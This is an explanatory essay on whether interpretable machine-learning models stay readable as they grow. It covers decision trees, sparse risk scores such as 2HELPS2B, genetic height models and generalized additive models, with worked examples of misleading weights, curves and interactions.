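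A readable tree may also be one of many that score almost as well as the best one. These trees form the *Rashomon set*. When Babbar and colleagues approximated these sets for trees of depth five, they found 27 trees for COMPAS, 380 for bicycle rentals and 1,422 for spam detection, though only 850 of the 1,422 were within the exact limit. An expert could choose the tree that makes the most sense. But a question's presence in one tree is poor evidence that it matters, because another tree may do just as well without it. Computing the full set is even harder than finding one tree, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports that exact methods struggle with larger datasets, especially those with many inputs.

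### Conditions that make no difference

A short path seems to give the exact reason for a decision, but some of its conditions may be irrelevant. This can happen even in the smallest possible tree. The loan tree described earlier asks about heavy credit use, then a short time in employment, then youth. Consider a young applicant who uses a lot of credit and has held her job for years. Her path is:

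heavy credit use → *not* recently employed → young → flag

The second condition doesn't affect the verdict. Any young applicant with heavy credit use scores at least 5 + 1 = 6 points, so the lender would flag her regardless of her job history. Worse, a reader might conclude that her long employment counted against her, when short employment is what adds points. Reordering the last two questions doesn't help, because the redundant condition then appears in a different applicant's path.

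Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva examined this problem in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022). A condition is redundant if it can be dropped from the path and every endpoint that the remaining conditions allow still gives the same answer. In the example, dropping the employment condition leaves two possible endpoints, and both give the answer "flag".

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance-Aware Rule*, trace irrelevant conditions to the way trees split data. Every useful yes/no question raises the share of a class in one branch and lowers it in the other. Suppose the four combinations of employment and age are equally common among applicants with heavy credit use, and the lender flags 75% of this group. The share rises to 100% among those employed for a short time and falls to 50% among the rest. The young applicant's path passes through the second group,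 so the employment question moved her away from the final verdict before the age question settled it. They note that such conditions still appear in modern optimal trees. Their method deletes conditions that are irrelevant both to the tree's structure and to the data, and keeps those whose removal would make a rule less reliable.

An applicant therefore can't tell which conditions on her path through a large tree mattered without checking other parts of the tree. Software can do this and produce a shorter explanation that is still exact, but she has to trust the software or repeat the check herself.

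### Games, forests and photographs

Trees face a harder test when the data aren't a table of records. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method that turns a neural network that plays a game into a decision tree. The tree plays the game, and the network supplies the move it would make in each position. VIPER adds these positions and moves to the training data, gives more weight to positions where a bad move would do more damage, and builds a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the tree that plays best.

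VIPER produced a tree that plays the Atari game Pong well, but it had hundreds of nodes, far more than the trees in any of the reading experiments. Its inputs were the positions and movements of the ball and paddles, which a separate step had already extracted from the raw pixels. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted a policy that a computer could verify, for instance by proving that it would never miss the ball in a simplified version of the game. A tree is well suited to this even when it is too large for a person to simulate, so it keeps a good deal of algorithmic transparency as it grows.

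Random forests become unreadable much sooner than single trees. A random forest trains many trees on varied samples of the data and combines their votes. In one experiment, Tu and Fan used a forest of 500 trees to rank the inputs that a single tree could use. If each tree in the forest applied just five tests to a borrower, a reader would have to follow 2,500 tests to reproduce one prediction. Each test would still have a clear meaning, so a forest can remain decomposable, but no single path through a tree explains the result. The inputs for a readable tree may therefore be chosen using a model too large to read.

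Photographs pose a different problem, because a question about the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing. Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid such questions by first using a neural network to convert the photograph into a list of learned features. An ordinary classifier would then compare this list with a set of weights for each class. The neural-backed version groups classes with similar weights into a tree, and at each split sends the image towards the group whose average weights best match its features.

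Wan and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A tree that divides 1,000 classes in two at every step has 999 splits, but a photograph passes through only a small fraction of them. People name the decisions along this path, such as animal rather than vehicle, then dog rather than cat, by inspecting the classes on each side of a split. The calculation at the split uses only the learned features, so a split that separates animals from vehicles might respond to grass and roads. Wan and colleagues tested some of the names by checking where the tree sent photographs of classes it hadn't seen in training. Such a test can expose a bad label, but the features remain as hard to read as in the original network.

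## Do sparse linear models keep their meaning with more inputs?

A linear model can find which of two numbers is larger by subtracting one from the other, while a decision tree may need hundreds of endpoints to do the same. Linear models can also be very short. Hospitals in Texas estimate a patient's risk of seizures by adding up six small numbers. But when many inputs each have a small effect, more data can turn a linear model into a sum of thousands of terms, which a reader can examine only piece by piece. Even in a short model, a weight can be misleading because its value depends on which other inputs the model contains.

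### From weights to points

Logistic regression, the linear model for yes/no outcomes, uses two formulas:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimize *loss*, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. It almost never sets a weight to exactly zero, so a table with 87 columns normally produces a model with 87 terms.

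The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, produces a *sparse* model, one in which most weights are zero. It minimizes

loss + γ × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

where γ is a penalty that the user sets. The effect is easiest to see when the loss is half the average squared error and the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale. The lasso then moves every weight towards zero by γ, and a weight that reaches zero stays there. If γ is 0.3, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.

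A penalty large enough to remove most inputs also shrinks the weights of those that remain. Rounding these weights to whole points distorts them further. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give the example of a lasso model whose largest weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding changes them to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which makes the first three inputs equally important and removes the rest. When Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, tried simple rounding on data from a bank's telemarketing campaign, every weight became zero, so the score gave all clients the same risk.

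Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, searches for whole-number points from the start. It minimizes

loss + C × number of inputs used

with each input worth between −5 and 5 points. An input costs the same however many points it carries, so the penalty doesn't shrink the important ones. The difficulty is the number of candidates. There are about 500 trillion ways to choose six of 87 inputs and give each a non-zero number of points. Like the tree-building algorithm GOSDT, RiskSLIM uses bounds to discard whole groups of candidates at once. If it finishes, it has proved that no score within the user's constraints has a lower total. This is an unusually strong form of algorithmic transparency, but it isn't always available. With a limit of five inputs and 20 minutes, RiskSLIM finished the proof on two of six datasets. On a set of spam emails, the best possible total could still have been 28%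 lower than the one it had found.

### A score in use

Ustun and Rudin used RiskSLIM with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict seizures from EEG recordings, which track electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. They had 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals and 87 possible inputs. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, uses six:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
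| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three specified periodic or rhythmic patterns | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The logistic formula with w₀ = −3 gives a risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours of below 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3 and over 95% for 6 or more. For example, a patient with earlier seizures and brief rhythmic discharges scores 1 + 2 = 3. Adding w₀ gives 3 − 3 = 0, which the formula converts to a risk of 50%. Anyone can do this sum, and a neurologist knows what each finding in it means.

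The short score loses little accuracy. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has a seizure above one who doesn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819, against about 0.845 for logistic models with 26 to 29 inputs. A conference abstract, *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction*, reports a similar AUC of 0.804 in 2,111 new patients.

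In January 2025 the University of Texas Medical Branch added the score to its EEG reports, with a recommendation on how long to monitor each patient. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring of low-risk patients fell by 22.5%. That figure matches the drop from December to February, but the averages for the two months before the change and the four months after it differ by about 16%. After the change, doctors detected seizures during monitoring in 18 patients, all of whom had scored above 2, and in none of the 101 patients who scored 2 or less.

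The comparison is small and has no control group, but it shows two limits of a readable score. First, doctors only partly followed it, monitoring patients with a score of 0 for an average of 16.4 hours instead of the recommended one hour. Second, the original risk table would have predicted about 17 seizures among the 101 low-scoring patients. Many of these patients were on ordinary wards, whereas Ustun and Rudin's data came from intensive care, so the table may overstate the risk for ward patients. Shorter monitoring may also have missed some seizures. Because there are so few possible scores, a hospital can easily compare each predicted risk with its own results.

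### Thousands of small effects

2HELPS2B stayed short because its designers limited its size. Genetic predictions of height show what can happen without a limit. At each place where human DNA commonly varies, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. Geneticists can predict height with a linear model:

height = constant + sum of (effect of variant × number of copies)

They usually choose the variants by testing each one separately instead of using the lasso. Because they test more than a million variants, they count an association only if the probability of seeing one at least that strong by chance is below 5 in 100 million.

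Studies have found many more genetic associations with height as their samples have grown. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three such studies together included more than 50,000 samples and found 54 regions of the genome associated with height, which explained about 5% of the variation. A 2010 study of more than 180,000 people found 180 regions. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, these explained about 10% of the variation, although twin studies attribute about 80% to genes. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined data from about 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants in 7,209 regions.

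Methods of counting differ between studies. *Unraveling the genetic links between stature and disease in East Asians* found 293 regions in only 120,301 people, more than the 2010 study found in a larger sample. But Yengo and colleagues also analysed each ancestry group separately, using the same basic method:

| Predominant ancestry | People | Variants found |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 77,890 | 69 |
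| African | 293,593 | 453 |
| Hispanic | 455,180 | 1,511 |
| East Asian | 472,730 | 918 |
| European | 4,080,687 | 9,863 |

Larger samples find more variants because the uncertainty in an estimated effect shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a study 100 times as large can detect effects one tenth the size. For example, if a variant makes up half of all copies in the population and heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the variant must change height by about 2.4 mm per copy to pass the test with 50,000 people, but only 0.24 mm with 5 million. Sample size isn't the only influence, since the Hispanic group yielded more variants than the slightly larger East Asian one.

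Unlike the trees that kept adding branches to fit noise, this model grew by adding small effects that were real, so deleting them would discard information. The 7,209 regions cover about 21% of the genome and, in people of European ancestry, contain nearly all the variation in height that common variants can explain. Larger studies should therefore find few new regions of this kind, but the model already has far more variants than a person can follow. At one second per variant, adding up a single prediction from all 12,111 would take more than three hours. The model is sparse only in the sense that it uses less than 1% of the 1.4 million variants the researchers tested.

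Each term still has a stated meaning, a fraction of a millimetre of height per copy of a variant, but that number may not reflect the variant's own effect. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect can be a marker for a nearby variant that does affect height. One variant in the gene *PAWR* is associated with about 2.4 mm of extra height per copy in people of African ancestry and with almost no difference in Europeans. Yengo and colleagues can't tell whether the variant's effect differs between the two groups or whether it marks different nearby variants in each.

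Groups of variants are easier to interpret than individual ones. Twenty-five of the variants lie close together near *ACAN*, a gene in which mutations cause short stature, and the variants overall tend to cluster around genes involved in disorders of skeletal growth. A geneticist can learn some biology from this pattern without reading 12,111 weights.

### Billions of coefficients

Advertising models had grown much larger by 2013. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the logistic regression Google used to estimate the chance that a user would click on an ad. The model had billions of coefficients, and its inputs came from the search query, the ad's text and other data about the ad.

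Google's engineers used a lasso penalty mainly to save memory, because the model had to run in many data centres and a coefficient of zero takes up no space. Even with the penalty, ordinary training in small steps rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero, so they used an algorithm that recalculates each coefficient from a running total and sets it to zero unless the total is large enough. A cruder method, which ignored an input until it had appeared often enough, needed more than three times as many non-zero coefficients for the same accuracy.

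Each prediction used only a small part of the model, because typically only a few hundred inputs were non-zero for any one ad and query. An engineer could in principle list those terms and see which raised the estimate, much as a reader can follow one path through a large decision tree. Each term also still referred to a named input, because the engineers decided against hashing. Hashing saves memory by assigning inputs to a fixed number of slots, so unrelated inputs can share a coefficient. The engineers tested it and found that it saved too little memory to be worthwhile, and they preferred to keep the inputs interpretable.

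Google's engineers needed more than the names of the inputs to understand a whole model. In some models, half of the distinct inputs appeared only once in billions of training examples. To find problems, the engineers built a tool that compared the accuracy of different models by country, query topic and page layout. They also kept an index of thousands of types of input, recording which were out of date and which models used them. The model remained largely decomposable, but only because people maintained a catalogue of what its inputs meant.

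### When a correct weight misleads

A short model avoids these size problems, but its weights still need careful reading. One of Ustun and Rudin's scores detects spam with five inputs. It adds points for dollar signs and the words "remove" and "free", and subtracts points for "HP" and "George". Presumably the legitimate emails came from someone named George with a connection to the company HP. Because the score is short, a reader can see at once that it would work badly on other people's email.

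Some misleading weights look perfectly reasonable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) presents an example based on earlier work by Haufe and colleagues, which is easy to picture with parcels. A courier wants to know the weight of a parcel's contents, s, and has two measurements: the weight of the packed parcel, s + d, and the weight of the empty box, d. The exact solution is

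s = 1 × (s + d) − 1 × d

The box's coefficient in the model is −1, equal in size and opposite in sign to the packed parcel's. If heavy and light boxes are equally likely to have heavy contents, d alone gives no information about s, and the negative coefficient doesn't mean that heavier boxes hold lighter goods. The model uses d only to remove the irrelevant part of the other measurement. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*.

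The lasso doesn't reliably remove suppressors. If s and d have equal variance and the loss is half the average squared error, a lasso with penalty γ gives the packed parcel a coefficient of 1 − 2γ and the box a coefficient of −(1 − 3γ). With γ = 0.1, these are 0.8 and −0.7, and the model leaves only 5% of the variation in the contents unexplained. The lasso removes the box when γ reaches ⅓, but by then 56% is unexplained, so a penalty chosen for accuracy would keep the suppressor.

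Post-hoc explanations don't solve the problem either. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular explanation methods on artificial linear data and found that many performed poorly when suppressors were present. This result depends on the paper's definition of importance, which requires an input to have a statistical association with the target. An engineer asking what the model uses would rightly call the box important, because the model needs it. The weight of −1 accurately describes the model's calculation, and the error is treating it as a fact about parcels.

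The distinction matters when people act on an explanation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without changing the real outcome. If the courier's customer enters a heavier box on the form, the estimate of the contents falls, but the contents weigh the same. A loan applicant who acts on such an explanation might improve her score without becoming more likely to repay.

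A simple precaution is to show each input's correlation with the target next to its weight. In the parcel example, the correlations are 0.71 for the packed parcel and 0 for the box. A large weight beside a correlation of zero suggests that the model uses the input to correct another one. Judged by correlation alone, the box would wrongly seem useless to the model.

### Which of two similar inputs?

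A model can also leave out an input that matters. Suppose a lender has two nearly identical columns, income from tax returns and income from payslips, and the best prediction gives them a combined weight of 2. The lasso's penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights, so it is the same for every way of dividing this total:

| Weights | Sum (lasso) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
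| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

The penalty therefore doesn't determine which input the model keeps, so the choice depends on small accidents in the data. A model fitted to one year's applicants may rely on tax returns, while one fitted to the next year's may rely on payslips. Someone comparing the two might think lending had changed. Ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, divides the weight evenly and is more stable, but the model is longer because it keeps both inputs. Correlated inputs cause similar trouble in generalized additive models.

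Liu and colleagues found such near-ties in real data. They built two scores from the same records of patients who had biopsies for breast lesions. Both use an irregular shape, a circumscribed margin, a spiculated (spiky) margin and an age of 60 or over, and each feature gets the same points in both scores. The first also subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the second adds one point for an age of 45 or over. Their AUCs on new patients were 0.853 and 0.859. A doctor who saw only the second score might conclude that an oval shape is irrelevant, but that doesn't follow, because the first score uses it and performs almost as well.

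Near-ties also slow the search for the best score, because the algorithm has to examine more candidates to prove which is best. On FICO's credit data, whose inputs are highly correlated, RiskSLIM exceeded a 15-minute limit for every score with more than one input. Liu and colleagues' method, FasterRisk, takes minutes. It adds inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step, then swaps individual inputs to find alternatives that are almost as good. Unlike RiskSLIM, it doesn't prove that no better score exists, but it produces a set of good scores that shows which inputs can replace each other.

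### A short sum of unnamed features

Sparse models can also simplify the final layer of a neural network, which in a typical image classifier computes a weighted sum of the learned features for each class. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, that layer has about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) keep the rest of the network unchanged and fit a new final layer with a combination of the lasso and ridge penalties. Each class then depends on far fewer features. The method works for any deep network with a linear final layer, and they applied it to images and text.

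They also designed experiments to test whether people could predict such a model's output, find misleading correlations that it had learned and explain its mistakes. A short list of features makes these tasks easier because there are fewer features to check. But the features don't come with names like "earlier seizures", so someone has to work out what each one detects, for example by looking at the photographs that activate it most strongly. This is a post-hoc explanation of the underlying network. If someone labels a feature incorrectly, the explanation of the model's output will be wrong even though the sum is correct.

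Suppressors could make this harder. Suppose one feature responds to both fur and bright light, and another responds only to bright light. The final layer may subtract the second from the first to isolate fur. A person inspecting the second feature would find photographs of brightly lit scenes and might conclude that the classifier wrongly treats bright light as evidence against a furry animal. Deleting the feature to fix this apparent fault would make the classifier more sensitive to bright light.

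## Do generalized additive models stay readable with more features and interactions?

A generalized additive model has a curve for each input instead of a weight, so it can represent a risk that stays flat until the age of 50 and then climbs. A single curve is as easy to read in a model with 4,000 inputs as in one with 40. But nobody can look carefully at 4,000 curves, and interactions between inputs add many more graphs. Different sets of curves can also produce the same predictions, so a graph that is easy to read can still mislead.

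### Building the curves

To handle different kinds of outcome, the full formula applies a *link function*, g, to the expected outcome:

g(expected outcome) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β is the constant, and the link function g puts the outcome on a scale where the effects of the curves add up. For a yes/no outcome, g is usually the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression. A curve that contributes +1 then multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This raises a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%, so a reader needs the total score to convert a point on a curve into a change in probability. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* accordingly treats the extent to which additive models are simulatable and decomposable as dependent on the link function and any interactions.

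Statisticians traditionally fit smooth curves called splines. The *explainable boosting machine* uses small decision trees instead, as Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* It starts from a constant prediction and measures the errors. It fits a small tree to those errors using only one input, such as age, and adds the tree's output to the prediction. Then it fits a tree to the remaining errors using only the next input, and it cycles through all the inputs this way many times. It stops when predictions on held-out data no longer improve. It repeats the whole procedure on several random samples of the data and averages the results.

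Such a model may contain millions of trees, far more than the random forests that are too large to read. But each tree uses a single input, so all the trees for age add up to one stepped curve, which a reader can study instead of the trees. To include interactions, the algorithm searches for pairs of inputs that explain the errors the curves leave. Each pair it adds becomes a heat map, a grid whose colours show the effect of every combination of the two inputs' values.

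### The asthma graph

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one rule-based model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

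The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct that pattern, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression for use with patients, although on one dataset its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for a neural network.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 graphs, one for each of its 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. The asthma graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and an expert could fix this by deleting or redrawing the graph. Every graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves their average risk score unchanged. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression or a random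 forest on these data.

Other graphs revealed unexpected problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the pattern for chest pain had gone unnoticed in the 1990s because the rule-based model had no rule about it. The odd shape of the heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded all normal rates as zero.

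The graph doesn't show whether a pattern is a mistake, because that depends on how people use the model. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but said it needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatments. Deleting the asthma graph differs from removing asthma from the data and retraining, because a retrained model could shift part of the effect to a related input, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to recognize.

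### From 56 graphs to 4,456

A model with p inputs has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs of inputs, so the number of pairs grows roughly as p².

| Inputs | Possible pairs | Pairs in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | – |
| 46 (pneumonia) | 1,035 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | – |
| 3,956 (hospital readmission) | 7,822,990 | 500 |

The last row comes from a second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on data from 195,901 patients. Looking through its 4,456 graphs once, at ten seconds each, would take more than 12 hours. They accept that experts cannot examine so many graphs carefully, and suggest sorting them by importance.

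Explaining one patient's prediction is much easier, because each graph contributes a single number. The researchers found that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk of readmission, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, mostly ones used in cancer treatment. Together, these six contributions added 1.54 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. A doctor could reasonably infer that the patient was having aggressive chemotherapy.

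However, the patient-by-patient view makes it harder to find something like the asthma problem. Nobody would have looked for it in the records of a patient with a low predicted risk, and a graph that matters to only a few patients ranks low by average importance. Caruana and colleagues suggest also ranking graphs by their largest effect on any patient, which would help with rare but strong effects.

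Several recent methods try to reduce the number or complexity of the graphs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models to choose the interactions, and notes a reason to include as few as possible. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), which models networks of connected items, builds each interaction by multiplying two curves. With 20 features and 10 patterns of connection, 30 curves replace 200 pair graphs, but the reader has to multiply them. *BAM* (2026) restricts each curve to a short formula because free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own.

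### Curves that cancel out

Similar inputs make the weights of a linear model unstable, and curves allow more ways for this to happen. *Concurvity* occurs when the curves for some inputs can imitate the curve for another. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, demonstrate it with two inputs that have no linear correlation at all. One is a number z, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the other is its size without the sign, |z|. If the outcome equals |z|, all of these models predict it perfectly:

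| Curve for z | Curve for \|z\| |
|---|---|
| Flat | Rises with slope 1 |
| V-shaped, slope 1 on each side | Flat |
| Upside-down V, slope 2 on each side | Rises with slope 3 |

Someone who saw only the upside-down V would conclude that the outcome falls as z moves away from zero, when it actually rises. When Siems and colleagues trained an additive model on such data, the outputs of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

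They found the same problem in census data on California house prices. They trained a model 60 times, changing only its random starting weights. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, and the apparent importance of correlated inputs varied widely between runs. They then added a penalty equal to the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves. The penalty reduced this average from about 0.2 to 0.05 but increased the prediction error by about 10%.

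The penalty, like the lasso, pushes the model to rely on one of two correlated inputs, and the choice can be arbitrary. In the California models, some runs relied more on latitude and others more on longitude.

### One prediction, several interactions

Adding pairs creates a further ambiguity, because a model can store the same effect in a curve or in a heat map. Suppose a lender's risk score rises by 1 only when an applicant has both heavy credit use and a new job. There are at least two ways to write this:

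| | Heavy credit use | New job | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0 | +1 if both apply |
| Version B | +1 | +1 | −1 if either or both apply |

With both conditions, version B gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With only one, it gives 1 − 1 = 0. The two versions make identical predictions, but a reader of version A would think that neither condition matters alone and that they reinforce each other, while a reader of version B would think that each is dangerous alone and that having both is less dangerous than the two risks added together.

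Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, solve this by requiring an interaction to contain only what single-input curves cannot express. Their algorithm calculates the average of each row and column in the heat map, subtracts it there and adds it to the corresponding curve. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero, then moves the averages of the curves into the constant. If all four combinations of credit use and employment are equally common, versions A and B both turn into:

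- a constant of 0.25
- +0.25 for heavy credit use, −0.25 without it
- +0.25 for a new job, −0.25 without one
- an interaction of +0.25 if the applicant has both conditions or neither, and −0.25 if she has just one.

Purification can make a large difference. In one model of California house prices, the original heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, the map showed the separate influences of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

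The result depends on how common each combination of inputs is, because that determines the averages. Lengerich and colleagues tried treating all combinations as equally common, using their frequencies in the training data, and mixing the two. In a model of deaths in intensive care, these choices produced noticeably different curves for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. The right choice is the true distribution of patients, which nobody knows exactly. Explainable boosting machines reduce the problem by learning the single-input curves before adding pairs, but Lengerich and colleagues found that they don't eliminate it.

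### Equal accuracy, different curves

Chang and colleagues compared several ways of fitting additive models without interactions on ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 records. Four methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, yet some of their graphs differed sharply. On the COMPAS data, a spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending. A variant of the boosting machine that works on the most useful input at each step, instead of taking the inputs in turn, showed almost none. This variant was slightly more accurate, but it may have picked up the same information from inputs correlated with race.

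Models that rely on few inputs can be less accurate for small groups. An input that matters mainly to a small group does little for overall accuracy, so an algorithm that favours the most useful inputs tends to neglect it. On census income data, the variant's loss was 5% higher than the standard boosting machine's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other".

The fitting method also affects which details are visible. In intensive-care data, the boosting machine's risk curve for a measure of blood oxygen dropped suddenly at 332. Doctors usually hadn't taken this measurement in healthier patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. The spline curve was too smooth to show the drop and underestimated the risk for patients whose measured values were near 332. The boosting machine's curves also showed dips in risk at blood pressures of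 about 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these levels.

But a sudden jump isn't always real. When the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based methods still produced an abrupt jump at 225. Checking whether a different fitting method also finds a surprising jump can help show whether it is real. These disagreements between methods have little to do with scale, since the COMPAS data have only six inputs.

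### A hundred thousand inputs

*Neural additive models* replace the trees with a small neural network for each input. Each network's output can still be drawn as a curve, so nobody needs to read its weights. However, a typical network has about 6,400 weights, so the total becomes large when there are many inputs. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, tested a neural additive model on a collection of articles from 20 online discussion groups, with one input for each of 146,016 words. It needed 984 million weights and could process only 23 articles per second.

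Their own *neural basis model* learns 100 curves that all the inputs share. Each input's curve is a weighted mixture of these:

fᵢ(x) = aᵢ₁h₁(x) + … + aᵢ₁₀₀h₁₀₀(x)

This reduced the model to 18 million weights and let it process about 9,000 articles per second. The curves were also more stable. When the researchers trained each kind of model 100 times on the California data, the standard deviation of the curves across runs averaged 0.99 for the neural additive model and 0.20 for the neural basis model.

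The whole California model fits in a single row of eight graphs. The article model has 146,016 curves, but a typical article contains only about 150 of the model's words, so a reader could still list the words that contributed to one prediction. Having 20 possible answers makes the curves harder to interpret, because a word that adds 1 to the score for "hockey" and 3 to the score for "baseball" can make hockey less likely even though it raises the hockey score.

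Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, include every pair of inputs, which means 10.7 billion pairs for the articles. Storing a weight for each would be impractical, so their *scalable polynomial additive model* uses a small number of squared sums. For two inputs,

(ax₁ + bx₂)² = a²x₁² + 2abx₁x₂ + b²x₂²

so two numbers, a and b, determine the weight of the pair. With more inputs, one squared sum covers all the pairs at once, and adding several such sums allows more varied patterns. Anyone can calculate the exact weight of a given pair, but no one could read them all. On photographs of birds that another network had converted into 278 named attributes, such as beak shape, the model performed competitively with only 6% of the possible pairs. That still leaves about 2,300.

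Dubey and colleagues also tested whether people could use such explanations, with 150 participants in each experiment. Participants studied eight birds, each shown with the model's choice between two species and the terms that contributed most to that choice. They then saw explanations for new birds, without the photographs, and guessed which species the model had chosen. With seven terms, they were right 71% of the time for the polynomial model, 67% for a linear model, and 65% for LIME, a post-hoc method applied to a neural network. Random guessing would give 50%. For both the polynomial model and LIME, accuracy was highest with seven terms and fell with longer explanations. The result supports short explanations, but it doesn't show that people who can use the seven largest terms understand a model with thousands.

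Some patterns involve more than two inputs. On data about forest types, Radenovic and colleagues raised accuracy from 89% to 96% by adding terms that combine three inputs, almost matching an ordinary neural network. They do not consider the larger model interpretable, because the combined effect of three inputs is hard to plot.

### Adding up patches of a photograph

An additive model of individual pixels would be useless for photographs, but a network can classify them by adding up evidence from small patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks, called BagNets, by modifying a standard image classifier. A BagNet scores each patch separately and combines the scores regardless of where the patches are. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring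 classes for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, a BagNet matched AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning popular in 2012.

The model adds up the contributions of the patches, so a reader can see exactly how much each one contributed to the answer. An ordinary heat map doesn't guarantee this. But each contribution is calculated by a deep network from all the pixels in the patch. A colour patch of 33 × 33 pixels has 3,267 numbers, so its contribution can't be plotted as a curve the way a single number's can. If a patch of water counts as evidence for a fish, the reader can find the patch but has to guess what about it the network responded to.

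### Language models as readers

If a model has too many graphs for a person to read, software might read them instead. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, converted each graph into text and gave it to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The whole pneumonia model was 43,592 tokens long, more than GPT-4 could accept at once, but no single graph was longer than 2,345. GPT-4 therefore described the graphs one at a time, then wrote a summary from those descriptions.

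On basic tests, GPT-4 correctly read 64 of 75 values and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. It recognized 11 of 12 graphs that only rose or only fell, but also put 9 of 50 others in that category, most of which almost fit. To test whether it relied on the graphs or on background knowledge, the researchers swapped the effects of being male and female in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male increased the chance of survival in this model, and called this counterintuitive. The researchers describe such tests as far from conclusive and didn't measure how much a summary of many summaries leaves out.

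Text written for easy reading can also differ from the model behind it. In one example from *Agentic-imodels* (2026), the software prints a simple linear equation while a hidden explainable boosting machine makes the predictions. The equation gives one input a constant slope of 1.54, but the hidden model's curve for that input has a threshold. A language model could read the equation correctly and still be wrong about the predictions near the threshold.

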